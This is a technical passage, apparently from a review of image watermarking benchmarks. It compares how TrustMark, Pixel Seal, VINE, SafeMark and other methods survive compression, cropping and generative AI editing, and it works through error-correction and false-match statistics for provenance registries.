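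The leading methods differ little in computing cost. At cloud prices, the cheapest qualifying network would mark a thousand 12-megapixel photographs for about three cents. RivaGAN is an exception. Its watermarks survived JPEG compression well, but it needed more than five seconds per megapixel.

Eighty-five pictures are enough to show that DWT-DCT fails and TrustMark-Q doesn't, but too few to rank methods whose scores differ by a few thousandths. A "worst collection" may contain only eight pictures. The collections are photographic, so the results may not carry over to charts, drawings or scanned pages, where flat areas make a signal harder to hide. The benchmark covers only models that anyone can download, which excludes Google's SynthID, a widely used system with few public details.

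The brightness result applies to mild changes. In their own tests, Souček and colleagues applied a range of changes to pixel values, such as brightness adjustments. On photographs, Pixel Seal kept an average of 98% of its bits, Watermark Anything 90% and TrustMark-P 84%.

### Why cropping separates the methods

Cropping produced the largest differences between watermarks in the benchmark. When the crop kept half the width and half the height, or a quarter of the area, bit accuracy fell to 0.503 for Video Seal and 0.510 for TrustMark-Q, which is chance level. It was 0.826 for Pixel Seal and 0.964 for Watermark Anything. TrustMark had already failed at the 70% crop, with a bit accuracy of 0.598.

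These accuracies are for payloads of very different lengths. By the capacity formula in the previous section, Pixel Seal's 256-bit payload at 0.826 accuracy still carries about 85 useful bits, and Watermark Anything's 32-bit payload at 0.964 carries about 25. Watermark Anything therefore recovers a short message with few errors, while Pixel Seal recovers a longer one with many.

The pixels that remain after a crop still contain their part of the watermark at full strength but, as with the block grids in the previous section, it is no longer at the positions the decoder reads. Suppose the crop keeps the middle half of each side and the decoder resizes the result to 256 × 256 pixels. The original columns 64 to 192 now fill the whole width, so a detail of the pattern at column 100 moves to column 72 and becomes twice as wide. Bistroń and Piotrowski note that compression, by contrast, weakens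 the signal but leaves it in place.

Training can teach a decoder to tolerate such shifts, but only if the noise layer produces them. In *Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking*, Fernandez, Souček and colleagues (2025) point out that two older systems, MBRS and CIN, trained on "fake cropping", in which the noise layer blacked out everything outside the crop but left the rest where it was. In the tests by Souček and colleagues, both systems read nearly every bit after compression but scored 0.52 on geometric changes. Pixel Seal, which trained on true crops, did far better on geometric changes.

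### Restoring the alignment

Engineers faced this problem long before neural networks. *Practical Deep Dispersed Watermarking with Synchronization and Fusion* (2023) describes two of the older remedies. One hides an extra template in the picture so that software can estimate the change and reverse it. The other writes the message into a mathematical transform of the picture that stays the same under certain geometric changes. Both tend to work only for the distortions they were built for. A decoder can also try many rotations and scales, but this is slow, and every attempt adds another chance of a false match.

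Watermark Anything largely avoids the need for alignment, because a crop removes some copies of its message and leaves others intact. Sander and colleagues cropped partly marked pictures to their upper left quarter and enlarged the result. The decoder still found the marked area accurately, except when the mark covered 95% of the picture. In that case, it tended to classify every pixel as marked.

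That robustness doesn't extend equally to every geometric change. Souček and colleagues, who work on a competing design, measured an average of 0.78 for Watermark Anything across all the geometric changes in their test, against 0.93 for Pixel Seal. This ranking is the reverse of the benchmark's crop result, probably because the average includes changes other than cropping.

SyncSeal, the system that Fernandez and colleagues built at Meta, adds a second invisible pattern whose only purpose is alignment. It carries no payload. A neural network examines the altered copy and estimates where each of its four corners lay in the original picture. With coordinates that run from −1 to 1 in both directions, the correct answer for the half-side crop above is

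(−0.5, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5), (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, 0.5).

Four pairs of corresponding points determine a homography, the 3 × 3 matrix that describes any combination of cropping, rotation, mirroring and change of perspective:

(q_x, q_y, 1) ∼ H · (p_x, p_y, 1).

In this equation, p is a point in the original, q is the same point in the copy, and ∼ means equal up to a scale factor. The software inverts H to move the picture back to its original position, then passes it to the ordinary watermark decoder. The training loss is the distance between the estimated and true corners, plus a discriminator term that keeps the pattern invisible.

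On 1,000 test photographs of 512 × 512 pixels, SyncSeal's estimates of the corners were off by an average of 7.3 pixels over many combinations of changes. After a rotation by 10 degrees, the error was half a pixel. SyncSeal was weakest when a change of perspective was combined with halved contrast, where the error was 90 pixels. After a crop, it was off by 4 pixels, while an earlier alignment method that also works without the original was off by 55. The earlier method did better on mirrored pictures.

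Realignment relies on a second pattern, which also changes the photograph. SyncSeal alone has a PSNR of 43.9 dB, and Pixel Seal at its default strength has 45.9 dB. If their patterns are unrelated, the two together come to about 42 dB, not far above the 40 dB below which professionals typically object. Realignment also can't restore the parts of the picture that a crop removed.

An independent test found that SyncSeal's benefit was more mixed. In *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (2026), Yao, Poór and colleagues from the University of Edinburgh and the company Garandor compared five watermarks under 55 transformations, with and without SyncSeal. They confined each watermark to one region of the picture. Loss of alignment did the most damage of the conventional distortions. SyncSeal reversed part of the loss, but the gain varied widely across watermarks and transformations. MaskWM, the design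 from *Mask Image Watermarking*, was the most robust of the five but also changed the pictures the most.

This comparison put TrustMark and Pixel Seal at a disadvantage because they are designed to cover the whole picture. The test is still relevant to a newspaper photograph that ends up as one panel of a collage. Payload recovery was generally worse when the marked region was smaller.

### How strong the mark must be, and why small pictures suffer

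Kazempourradi and colleagues ran Pixel Seal at five values of its strength factor. They added two of these, between 0.1 and the default of 0.2, after seeing that the threshold lay in that range.

| Pixel Seal strength | PSNR (dB) | FLIP error | Bit accuracy, JPEG 75 | Same, worst collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.6 | 0.016 | 0.907 | 0.863 |
| 0.125 | 49.8 | 0.020 | 0.965 | 0.936 |
| 0.15 | 48.3 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.980 |
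| 0.2 (default) | 45.9 | 0.030 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| 0.4 | 40.1 | 0.051 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The useful range is narrow. Below 0.15, the watermark fails the entry test on at least one collection. Going from 0.2 to 0.4 raises bit accuracy by only 0.001 and loses almost 6 dB. The team's combined score, which weighs visibility, robustness, speed and cost equally, is best at 0.15. For heavier compression, the team recommends moving towards 0.2, because 0.15 leaves little margin on small pictures.

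Most of the learned methods did worst on the Kodak collection, whose pictures measure only 768 × 512 pixels. Pixel Seal, which embeds 256 bits, has about 1,500 pixels per bit in these pictures, compared with nearly 47,000 in a 12-megapixel photograph. When the decoder shrinks a large photograph to its working size, it averages many pixels into one, and compression errors partly cancel out. With a small picture, it averages fewer pixels, so less of the error cancels out. Chunky Seal, which embeds 1,024 bits, has only 384 pixels per bit in a Kodak picture, and its accuracy there fell to 0.789.

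If the newspaper in the flood example publishes small web versions of its photographs, a watermark setting that its picture desk tested on camera originals might be too weak for the web versions.

### InvisMark in its own paper and in the benchmark

A designer's figures for a watermark can differ substantially from those of an outside test, as they do for Microsoft's InvisMark. In *InvisMark*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2024) reported a bit accuracy of 99.5% on photographs and 97.5% on AI-generated pictures after JPEG compression at a minimum quality of 50. In the outside benchmark, its bit accuracy was only 91.9% at quality 75, which is nominally milder compression.

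Part of the gap may come from the payload. Souček and colleagues noticed that 6 of InvisMark's 100 bits always have the same value because of how its designers drew messages during training. The benchmark compares all 100 bits with a random payload, so the decoder would get about half of those six wrong regardless of how the image was changed. This would explain why it almost never read a complete payload. Excluding the six bits would raise the bit accuracy from 91.9% to about 94.6%, still just short of the threshold.

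Picture size may account for some of the rest. Xu and colleagues designed InvisMark for high-resolution pictures and tested it only on those. When Souček and colleagues counted 94 bits and used large pictures, they measured 98% to 100% after compression, in line with the original paper. A publisher with large photographs can therefore expect InvisMark to do better than its benchmark average.

InvisMark reports 89.7% for a rival watermark, TrustMark-Q, on photographs after JPEG compression, whereas Kazempourradi and colleagues measured 99.9% at quality 75 and Souček and colleagues measured 100% across their compression tests. The settings differ, and Bistroń and Piotrowski warn that even the same label, such as "JPEG quality 50", can mean different amounts of damage depending on the software and the picture.

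### Rotation, screenshots and re-photographed pictures

The benchmark's 14 changes for image watermarks include no rotation, but Xu and colleagues tested random rotations of up to 10 degrees. On photographs, InvisMark kept 97.4% of its bits, TrustMark-Q 68.7% and the classical DWT-DCT-SVD 52.6%. InvisMark had trained on this same range of angles, so its score doesn't predict how it would do at 20 degrees. TrustMark did much better on crops that kept at least three quarters of the area (96.8%), so it fails somewhere between those crops and the benchmark's 70% crop, which keeps about half the area.

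Kazempourradi and colleagues also tested TrustMark-Q on product photographs, using the wider set of changes from their fingerprint track. It held up comparatively well against noise, pasted text and emoji, and a moderate change of perspective. It failed after a 5-degree rotation, a skew or an added border, because these moved the pattern out of alignment with the decoder's grid. It also failed after larger rotations and screenshots.

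"Screenshot" here means the software pasted the picture into an image of an app's interface. The chat group in the flood example would face the same problem if the screenshot showed the whole post, with the photograph filling only part of the frame. Cropping the screenshot to the photograph's edges should undo most of the damage, because the remaining changes are mainly resizing and another round of compression.

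The benchmark approximates rephotographing a picture by combining changes in perspective and tone with blur, sensor noise and JPEG compression. TrustMark was fairly robust to this, but the simulation leaves out a printer's dot pattern and the texture of paper. StegaStamp was designed for printed photographs, but when Xu and colleagues retrained it, its PSNR was about 37 dB, well below what professionals accept.

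Platform uploads were also simulated, by shrinking the picture, compressing it at quality 70 and cropping it to 90% of its width and height. Real platforms choose their own sizes and formats and can change them at any time, so a publisher would need to test each one by uploading marked pictures and decoding the copies that come back.

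## When do decoded bits identify the right record?

A single wrong bit can spoil a registry lookup, so Kazempourradi and colleagues measured exact recovery as well as bit accuracy. After JPEG compression at quality 75, they correctly decoded 98.8% of the bits embedded by Pixel Seal at strength 0.15, but recovered all 256 bits from only 27 of 85 pictures (31.8%).

An accuracy of 98.8% means an average of about three wrong bits out of 256 per picture. If every bit failed independently, 0.988²⁵⁶ of the pictures, or about 4.5%, would have no errors. The measured share is seven times higher because the errors cluster in some pictures. Suppose half the pictures keep 99.8% of their bits and the other half keep 97.8%. The average is still 98.8%, but exact recovery is about 60% in the first half and 0.3% in the second, or 30% overall. This invented example shows why exact recovery has to be measured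 rather than calculated from the average bit accuracy.

| Watermark (strength) | Bits to recover | Bit accuracy, JPEG 75 | Exact recovery, JPEG 75 | Exact recovery, mean of 14 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal (0.15) | 256 | 0.988 | 31.8% | 25.4% |
| Pixel Seal (0.2) | 256 | 0.998 | 76.5% | 59.0% |
| Watermark Anything (1) | 32 | 0.994 | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| TrustMark-P (0.8) | 61 | 0.977 | 84.7% | 72.1% |
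| TrustMark-Q (1) | 61 | 0.999 | 100% | 85.2% |

TrustMark-P has the lowest bit accuracy in the table, yet it returns the right identifier more often than Pixel Seal at either strength. Its shorter payload helps, as does its error-correcting code, which the other two watermarks lack.

### How an error-correcting code repairs the payload

An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that a decoder can find and correct a limited number of errors. The simplest one sends every bit three times, and the decoder takes a majority vote. TrustMark uses a BCH code, which needs fewer redundant bits. In the default mode, its 100 bits consist of 61 data bits, 35 parity bits and 4 bits that identify the mode.

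The embedding software computes the parity bits from the data bits by a fixed rule, so only 2⁶¹ of the 2⁹⁶ possible bit strings are valid codewords. Any two codewords differ in at least 11 places, so a string with up to five flipped bits is still closer to the original codeword than to any other. The decoder recomputes the parity from the data bits it received and compares the result with the parity bits it received. If five or fewer bits flipped, the decoder can use the differences to find them. If more flipped, it usually reports a failure, whereas a watermark without such a code returns a wrong identifier with no warning.

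No code of this kind can correct the bit errors in a badly misaligned picture. After a crop to 70% of each side, about 40 of TrustMark's 100 bits are wrong. TrustMark-Q's exact recovery rate across all 14 changes is 85.2%, close to the 12 out of 14 (85.7%) expected if it failed only on the two heaviest crops.

Average accuracy can also make an error-correcting code seem more reliable than it is. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *TrustMark FAQ* says that 96% accuracy on 100 bits "allows for 4 bit flips", which a BCH code can correct. But four is only the average, and even if errors were independent, about a third of pictures would have more than four among their data and parity bits.

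Pixel Seal has room for an error-correcting code. A standard 255-bit BCH code corrects 18 errors and carries 131 bits of data, which is more than enough for an identifier. If the reader has to recover an unknown identifier, Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend either adding such a code or using the default strength of 0.2.

### Testing for an expected payload

Sometimes the verifier already has a particular record in mind. Suppose the newspaper's picture desk finds what looks like its flood photograph on another website. The desk knows the identifier it embedded, so it only needs to check whether the decoded bits match that identifier more often than they would by chance. In this expected-payload test, a picture passes if at least k of its n decoded bits match the identifier.

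To choose k, one needs the chance that an unmarked picture passes. *Selecting a detection threshold* is easiest if the identifier was random, as *VideoMarkBench* (2025), a test of video watermarks, explains. The decoder's output for an unmarked picture can't depend on an identifier that someone drew at random, so each bit agrees with probability one half. This holds even if the decoder tends to output more ones than zeros. The number of agreeing bits then follows the binomial distribution, and the false-match probability is its upper tail:

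P(k, n) = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed over i from k to n.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n bits agree. For TrustMark's 100 bits, chance produces 50 agreements on average, with a standard deviation of 5. About 1.06 × 10²⁴ of the 2¹⁰⁰ (1.27 × 10³⁰) possible strings agree with the expected one in at least 74 places, or 0.83 in a million. With k = 73 it would be 2.35 in a million, so 74 is the lowest threshold that meets the benchmark's target of one in a million.

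A genuine copy can therefore have 26 wrong bits and still pass, whereas TrustMark's default code can correct only five. Longer payloads tolerate a larger share of errors. Watermark Anything needs 30 of its 32 bits (94%), but Pixel Seal needs only 167 of 256 (65%). All 85 pictures marked with Pixel Seal at strength 0.15 passed after JPEG compression, including the 58 whose payload contained errors. After the crop to half of each side, Pixel Seal keeps 82.6% of its bits, so a typical picture has about 211 correct bits and would pass easily. InvisMark never returned a complete payload after JPEG compression, but every picture marked with it passed.

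A 16-bit payload can't meet the target of one in a million. Even if the verifier requires all 16 bits to match, an unmarked file passes with probability 1/2¹⁶, or about 15 in a million. The shortest payload that can meet the target has 20 bits. All the image watermarks in the benchmark have long enough payloads, but several of the audio watermarks don't. Short payloads also allow few distinct identifiers, so random assignment can give two files the same one. When Kazempourradi and colleagues drew random 16-bit identifiers for 200 audio clips, two clips received the same identifier.

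### Searching without an expected payload

The chat group with the screenshot has no record in mind. If the decoded bits contain errors, the registry can compare them with every identifier it holds and return any that pass the test. As in a fingerprint search, the risk of a false match then grows with the registry. With N registered identifiers and a false-match probability p per comparison, the probability of at least one false match is at most

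min(1, N · p).

This is the union bound, and it doesn't require the comparisons to be independent of one another. With 1,000 identifiers and the threshold of 74, it gives at most 0.08% per lookup. With ten million identifiers, N · p is 8.3, so an unmarked picture would match about eight records on average. The threshold has to rise with the size of the registry:

| Agreeing bits required, of 100 | Wrong bits tolerated | False-match probability, one identifier | Expected false matches, ten million identifiers |
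|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 26 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.3 |
| 80 | 20 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0056 |
| 86 | 14 | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0000004 |

Under the same assumption of random agreement, a registry of ten million identifiers can keep false matches below one in a million lookups and still accept copies with 14 wrong bits. However, it has to compare each query with all ten million identifiers instead of using a direct lookup.

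An exact lookup avoids this search, but its risk of returning a wrong record depends on the fraction of possible identifiers that are registered. With ten million records, a random 32-bit string from Watermark Anything's decoder would match a record about 0.23% of the time. With the same number of records, TrustMark's default code and random 61-bit identifiers, the chance that a random string is corrected to a registered identifier is roughly one in a hundred trillion.

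### Why TrustMark's detector fires on unmarked pictures

A browser or platform that checks a picture for a watermark before contacting any registry has to rely on blind detection, which uses only the decoder's output. The example code on the Content Authenticity Initiative's *TrustMark* package page uses blind detection. The decoder returns a flag for whether a watermark is present, and the program prints the payload if the flag is set.

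Kazempourradi and colleagues ran this kind of detection on the 85 pictures before adding any watermark. They decoded each one four times: unaltered, compressed, shrunk to half size and cropped. Depending on the TrustMark variant, the detector reported a watermark at least once for 5.9% to 15.3% of the pictures. They attribute this to the decoder reporting a watermark whenever error correction succeeds, which sometimes happens with random bits.

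The size of this effect follows from counting. With r parity bits, there are 2⁹⁶⁻ʳ codewords among the 2⁹⁶ possible strings. A decoder that corrects up to t errors accepts every string within t flips of a codeword. These neighbourhoods don't overlap, so the accepted share of all strings is

[C(96, 0) + C(96, 1) + … + C(96, t)] / 2ʳ.

For the default mode, with 35 parity bits and five correctable errors, the predicted false detection rate is 64,593,561 / 34,359,738,368, or 0.19%. At that rate, the 340 decodes of each variant should produce fewer than one false detection, but the benchmark found between 7 and 15.

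The decoder also accepts modes other than the default. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Configuring TrustMark* lists four modes and states that the decoder automatically detects which one an image uses. The formula above gives the accepted shares in the last column.

| Mode | Data bits | Parity bits | Errors corrected | Random strings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCH_SUPER | 40 | 56 | 8 | 0.0002% |
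| BCH_5 (default) | 61 | 35 | 5 | 0.19% |
| BCH_4 | 68 | 28 | 4 | 1.3% |
| BCH_3 | 75 | 21 | 3 | 7.0% |

In the source code of *trustmark 0.2.2*, Adobe's Rust version, the decoder first tries the mode indicated by the four mode bits. If correction fails, it tries the other three modes in turn, in case the mode bits were damaged. A decoder like this would accept about 8.4% of random strings, mostly through the mode with the fewest parity bits.

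That is too high to match the benchmark, in which the four variants together reported a watermark in 44 of 1,360 decodes, or 3.2%. A slightly stricter decoder that tried the weakest mode only when the mode bits indicated it, as they do in a quarter of random strings, would also accept 3.2%. The agreement may be partly luck, since four decodes of one picture are not independent trials. But the default mode alone can't explain the result.

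A publisher therefore can't lower the false detection rate just by choosing a stronger code for its own pictures, because the verifier's decoder also has to reject the weaker modes. If the decoder accepted only BCH_SUPER, about two random strings in a million would pass, and its 40 data bits would still allow about a trillion identifiers. Another remedy is to reserve some bits for a preset value and reject any payload that lacks it. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) describes this approach in PRCMark, a watermark for generated images. The extra check bits guarantee a fixed false-positive rate but leave less redundancy for correcting errors.

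A false detection seldom leads to a wrong record, because the meaningless identifier is almost certainly not in the registry. It does harm when software treats the detection itself as evidence, for instance by labelling a picture as having Content Credentials. False detections also weaken the argument, from the first section, that with a readable watermark a browser need not query the registry about every image.

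### What 85 pictures without a false match can show

When Kazempourradi and colleagues applied the expected-payload test to the same TrustMark decodes, with the threshold of 74, no unmarked picture passed. The other image watermarks for which they reported this test also produced no false matches. These results do not demonstrate a false-match rate of one in a million.

If the true rate of false matches per picture were q, the chance of seeing none in 85 pictures would be (1 − q)⁸⁵. This chance falls to 2.5% at q = 4.2%, which is the upper limit of the usual two-sided 95% interval. The calculation counts pictures rather than the 340 decodes because the four versions of a picture tend to succeed or fail together. An upper limit below one in a thousand would require 3,688 pictures without a false match, and one below one in a million would require about 3.7 million. Larger tests are also far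 too small to reach one in a million. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* reports no false positives on 10,000 unmarked images for any of the watermarks it compared, which puts the upper limit at about 0.04% by the same calculation.

The figure of 8.3 in 10 million therefore rests on the binomial calculation, and testing on pictures can only show whether its assumptions are badly wrong. To check this, the team also compared each decode with 50 unrelated payloads, making 17,000 comparisons per watermark. The highest agreement for each TrustMark variant was between 69 and 71 bits. Fair coin flips would be expected to reach 69 or more once or twice in that many comparisons, so the result gives no sign that the assumptions are badly wrong. But all 17,000 comparisons reuse the same 85 pictures and the same 50 payloads.

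The assumption is also a little less reliable for TrustMark than for a fully random payload. TrustMark's four mode bits are the same in every picture that uses the default mode, and its parity bits are computed from the data bits. If the decoder regularly output bits close to a valid codeword for some kind of picture, such as charts or scanned pages, the records with similar identifiers would get more false matches than the formula predicts. The blind detector's results varied by content even among the benchmark's photographs, where it fired on up to three of the eight panoramas.

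## Do watermarks survive editing by generative models?

Compression and cropping weaken or shift a watermark, but the pixels that reach the decoder still derive from the marked photograph. A generative model can replace them with new ones. Its edits fall into four cases, which are not equally hard on a watermark:

- Replacing a region: someone selects the rescue boat in the flood photograph and has the model paint a car there instead.
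- Following a text instruction, such as "make it night": the model redraws much or all of the picture but usually keeps the layout.
- Regeneration: the model rebuilds the whole picture with nearly the same appearance.
- Turning the picture into a video: the photograph is the starting point for a short clip.

### How rebuilding a picture discards faint detail

Most of the editors that researchers have tested are diffusion models, which are trained to estimate a clean picture from one covered in random noise. To edit a photograph, the software typically adds noise to it, and the model then removes the noise in steps, guided by a text prompt. The noise obscures faint detail, which the model replaces with detail typical of photographs. A watermark is faint by design and isn't typical of photographs, so the model tends not to restore it.

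Many of these models also use an autoencoder to compress the picture, then work on the compressed version. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, the 786,432 colour values of a 512 × 512 picture become 16,384 numbers. These are too few to keep every small variation, so the network that turns the numbers back into a picture has to fill in some of the texture.

In *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured which kinds of detail survive editing. They added a ring-shaped pattern to the low, middle or high frequencies of a picture, edited the picture with and without the pattern, and compared the results. Across 1,000 pictures, the editing models mostly erased patterns at middle and high frequencies, which correspond to fine detail. They left low-frequency patterns, which are broad and gradual, largely intact. Pixelation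 and out-of-focus blur had a similar effect, but JPEG compression did not. Stable Video Diffusion, a model that turns pictures into video, erased the patterns at all frequencies.

Learned watermarks tend to use fine detail because people rarely notice changes there. In *WaterVIB*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that EditGuard, a watermark from 2024, had 76% of its energy at middle and high frequencies, compared with 13% for natural pictures.

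In *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) passed watermarked images through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without adding noise and still detected every watermark from VINE, TrustMark and SleeperMark. When they had the model add and remove a little noise, at a strength of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, detection stayed at 100% for VINE and SleeperMark but fell to 31% for TrustMark.

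A watermark counts as detected here if at least 63 of 100 bits match the expected payload (33 of 48 for SleeperMark), which happens by chance for about 1% of unmarked pictures. The one-in-a-million test from the previous section requires 74 of 100. A registry would need a stricter threshold than the 1% one, so the detection rates below overstate what it could achieve.

### The regeneration theorem

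Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, proved a limit on what any watermark can withstand. They assume that the marked image x_w lies close to the original x:

‖x_w − x‖ ≤ Δ.

The double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel differences. Regeneration then has two steps. The software converts the marked image into some representation φ(x_w) and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in it. A procedure A, such as a diffusion model, rebuilds a picture from the result:

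x̂ = A(φ(x_w) + noise).

The representation φ can be the image's pixels or an autoencoder's compressed version of them. The distance between φ(x_w) and φ(x) is at most L · Δ, where the factor L describes how much φ shrinks the watermark.

Before the noise, the marked and unmarked versions are two distinct points. The noise turns each point into a cloud of possible positions. If the clouds overlap almost completely, nobody can tell which of the two a noisy point came from, and the rebuilding step can't restore the distinction because it receives only the noisy point. What remains is the textbook problem of telling two bell curves apart. For a detector with false-positive rate f, the share of marked images it misses is at least

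Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − f) − L · Δ / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With f at 1% and L · Δ equal to σ, every possible detector misses at least 91% of marked images, including detectors that nobody has invented yet. If L · Δ is five times σ, the guaranteed miss rate is only 0.4%, so the theorem rules out very little.

The amount of noise is therefore crucial. At a PSNR of 40 dB, a marked image of 256 × 256 pixels is about 1,131 brightness levels from the original by this measure, because tiny changes to 196,608 values add up. If the software added the noise directly to the pixels, σ would need to be about that large to make the two distances equal. Brightness only runs from 0 to 255, so that much noise would also destroy the picture. For a mark of this strength, the guarantee allows a usable picture only if the representation discards most of the watermark before the noise is added.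 For a neural representation, L must be computed separately for each image and watermark.

In practice, much less noise than the theorem requires is often enough, because the theorem covers even a detector that can compare the image with the unmarked original, which real decoders don't have. When Zhao and colleagues tested regeneration on four watermarks, it removed 98% of RivaGAN's marks while keeping the pictures' PSNR above 30 dB.

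Watermarks that change many pixels substantially but leave the content similar violate the assumption that Δ is small. Zhao and colleagues call these semantic watermarks and give Tree-Ring, which withstood their attack, as an example. They describe its mark as somewhat "visible" because the marked picture can look noticeably different from the unmarked one. A faint low-frequency watermark still satisfies the assumption, but a compressed representation probably keeps more of it, which makes L larger and the guarantee weaker. That would explain how VINE can survive mild regeneration without contradicting the theorem.

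### Training with an editor, or with a substitute

The obvious defence is to include an editor in the noise layer. Robust-Wide (2024) does this with InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows text instructions. Passing the gradient back through every denoising step can exhaust the computer's memory, so Robust-Wide truncates the gradient, passing it through only part of the process. Lu and colleagues report poor results from truncation. They also tried the straight-through method, which works for JPEG, but training from scratch did not converge. They suspect that a watermark trained on one editor will do less well against others.

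JigMark, also from 2024, avoids the gradient problem by treating the editor as a black box. It trains on pairs of pictures from before and after an edit, using contrastive learning, which teaches networks to give related examples similar outputs and unrelated ones different outputs. The resulting classifier detects whether a picture carries the mark but can't read a freely chosen message, so a browser could use it to learn that a record may exist but not which one.

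Lu and colleagues trained VINE using blur in place of a generative editor. Their frequency experiment had shown that blurring and editing destroy similar patterns, and blur takes little compute and lets gradients pass through. Adding five kinds of blur to the usual training distortions pushed the watermark towards low frequencies.

Low-frequency changes are easier to see, so VINE also needed a better encoder. It adapts SDXL-Turbo, a text-to-image model that produces a picture in a single step. The adapted model takes the photograph, a 100-bit payload and an empty text prompt, and outputs the marked photograph. Extra connections bypass the model's compressed representation to preserve detail from the original that compression would lose.

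Lu and colleagues also built W-Bench, a benchmark that compares eleven watermarks on all four kinds of edit, using seven editing models and algorithms. The decoder receives only the edited picture, and the detection threshold allows 0.1% false positives. Most of the watermarks failed. StegaStamp and MBRS survived some edits but reduced image quality. VINE did best overall, but its designers also made the benchmark.

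Wu and colleagues later tested VINE against a newer editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, which has twelve billion weights. They compared VINE with TrustMark, which was not designed for generative edits, and SleeperMark, which a text-to-image model adds while it generates a picture. The table shows how often they detected each watermark after an edit.

| Editor | Pictures | VINE | TrustMark | SleeperMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
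| DiffusionCLIP | Bedrooms | 99.8% | 95.0% | 99.6% |
| DiffusionCLIP | Churches | 100% | 96.0% | 99.9% |
| InstructPix2Pix | Bedrooms | 100% | 72.2% | 100% |
| InstructPix2Pix | Churches | 63.3% | 10.0% | 76.7% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | Bedrooms | 23.9% | 16.1% | 17.8% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | Churches | 42.2% | 41.7% | 33.9% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | Varied scenes | 65.0% | 60.6% | 75.0% |

VINE has a large lead over TrustMark on images edited with InstructPix2Pix, one of the editors in W-Bench, but that lead almost disappears with the newer FLUX.1 Kontext. Each FLUX.1 Kontext result comes from only 30 test images, each edited twice, so the remaining differences of a few points mean little. The results also depend on the editing instructions, which replaced the whole scene for bedrooms and churches ("a gothic cathedral") but included lighting changes and small additions, such as a butterfly, for varied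 scenes.

Small rotations and crops can also remove VINE's watermark, even if no generative model has edited the picture. Wu and colleagues found that rotating a picture by 2 degrees, or cropping it to 95% of its width and height, erased the mark almost completely. A publisher who chose VINE to withstand AI editing would therefore lose many marks to ordinary cropping.

### WaterVIB: discouraging dependence on texture

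He and colleagues blame the failures on how watermarks depend on the picture's own texture, which regeneration rewrites.

WaterVIB adds a small layer that limits how much information the decoder can use. During training, the layer replaces each feature with a random value drawn around a mean μ, with a spread σ that the network also learns:

U = μ + α · ε · σ.

Here ε is standard normal noise and α a fixed scale. The loss adds a penalty to the usual message term:

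L = L_rec + β · L_KL.

The penalty L_KL grows as the distribution of U moves away from a fixed distribution shared by all images. Passing on details of a particular image therefore increases the penalty, so training favours features needed for the message. After training, the software omits the noise and uses μ.

The strength β has a narrow useful range. When He and colleagues added the layer to HiDDeN, the share of wrong bits fell from 20.9% to 11.6% at the best β, but rose sharply when β was about a third higher because the layer then also discarded parts of the message.

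They also added it to EditGuard and tested edits that neither version had trained on. After local edits, both versions misread well under 1% of the bits. Regeneration of the whole picture was much harder:

| Model that rebuilt the picture | Wrong bits, EditGuard | Wrong bits, with WaterVIB |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Inpainting | 25.8% | 13.2% |
| SDXL | 25.9% | 14.6% |
| DDPM (trained on faces) | 61.5% | 20.2% |
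| Stable Diffusion 2 Inpainting | 48.7% | 35.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 48.6% | 38.3% |
| ControlNet-Inpainting | 48.9% | 38.4% |

EditGuard's payload has 100 bits. With WaterVIB, the average picture would pass the 74-bit test after regeneration by the first three models but not the others. Even the best result leaves about 13 wrong bits, but TrustMark's default error-correcting code repairs five. The mark could help confirm a record that the verifier already suspects is the right one, but finding the record from the mark alone would need a much stronger code and a shorter identifier. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was an especially harsh test because its rebuilt pictures had a PSNR of only about 16 dB.

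### SafeMark: changing the editor

Wu and colleagues first tested whether a better decoder could detect any watermark signal that remained after editing. They retrained the VINE and TrustMark decoders on pictures edited by FLUX.1 Kontext. Even with up to 3,200 edited pictures of bedrooms, detection stayed within five percentage points of the original decoders' results. Performance kept improving on the training edits but was barely better than guessing on new edits.

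A result from information theory suggests why. If the edited picture retains I bits of information about a random payload of B bits, the chance P that a decoder gets at least one bit wrong satisfies

P ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / B.

If only 20 bits of information about a 100-bit payload survive editing, at least 79% of decoded payloads will contain an error, whatever decoder is used. VINE's bit accuracy on edited bedroom images was 0.60, which the earlier capacity formula converts to about 3 useful bits out of 100. The retraining experiment is consistent with too little information surviving for any decoder to recover the payload, but it doesn't prove this. All 3,200 edits came from the same 50 photographs, and the decoder might have learned more from a larger collection.

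SafeMark instead trains the editor to preserve the watermark. For each training picture, the original editor produces a reference edit x_ref. The adapted editor produces its own version x_edit, and a frozen watermark decoder reads it. The loss is

L = λ_sem · |x_ref − x_edit| + λ_wm · max(0, τ − accuracy).

The first term keeps the edit close to what the user would otherwise have received, and the second penalises wrong bits. For FLUX.1 Kontext, the team trained a small add-on of 26 million weights that acts only in the last 6 of 28 denoising steps, when the layout is already settled. An early version acted in all 28 steps, and the editor failed to carry out some instructions.

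With the adapted editor, detection after FLUX.1 Kontext edits rose to between 97.8% and 100% for all three watermarks. An editor that added its training message to every picture would score equally well, so Wu and colleagues ran two checks. At most 1.1% of unmarked pictures passed the detection test after the adapted editor changed them. When pictures carried new random messages, the decoder read 92% to 99% of the message bits correctly after the edit.

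For TrustMark, average bit accuracy ranged from 0.92 to 0.97, or three to eight wrong bits per 100. Many payloads would therefore still contain more errors than its default error-correcting code can repair. The edits also lost some fine texture that users had asked for, such as brush strokes and streaks of rain.

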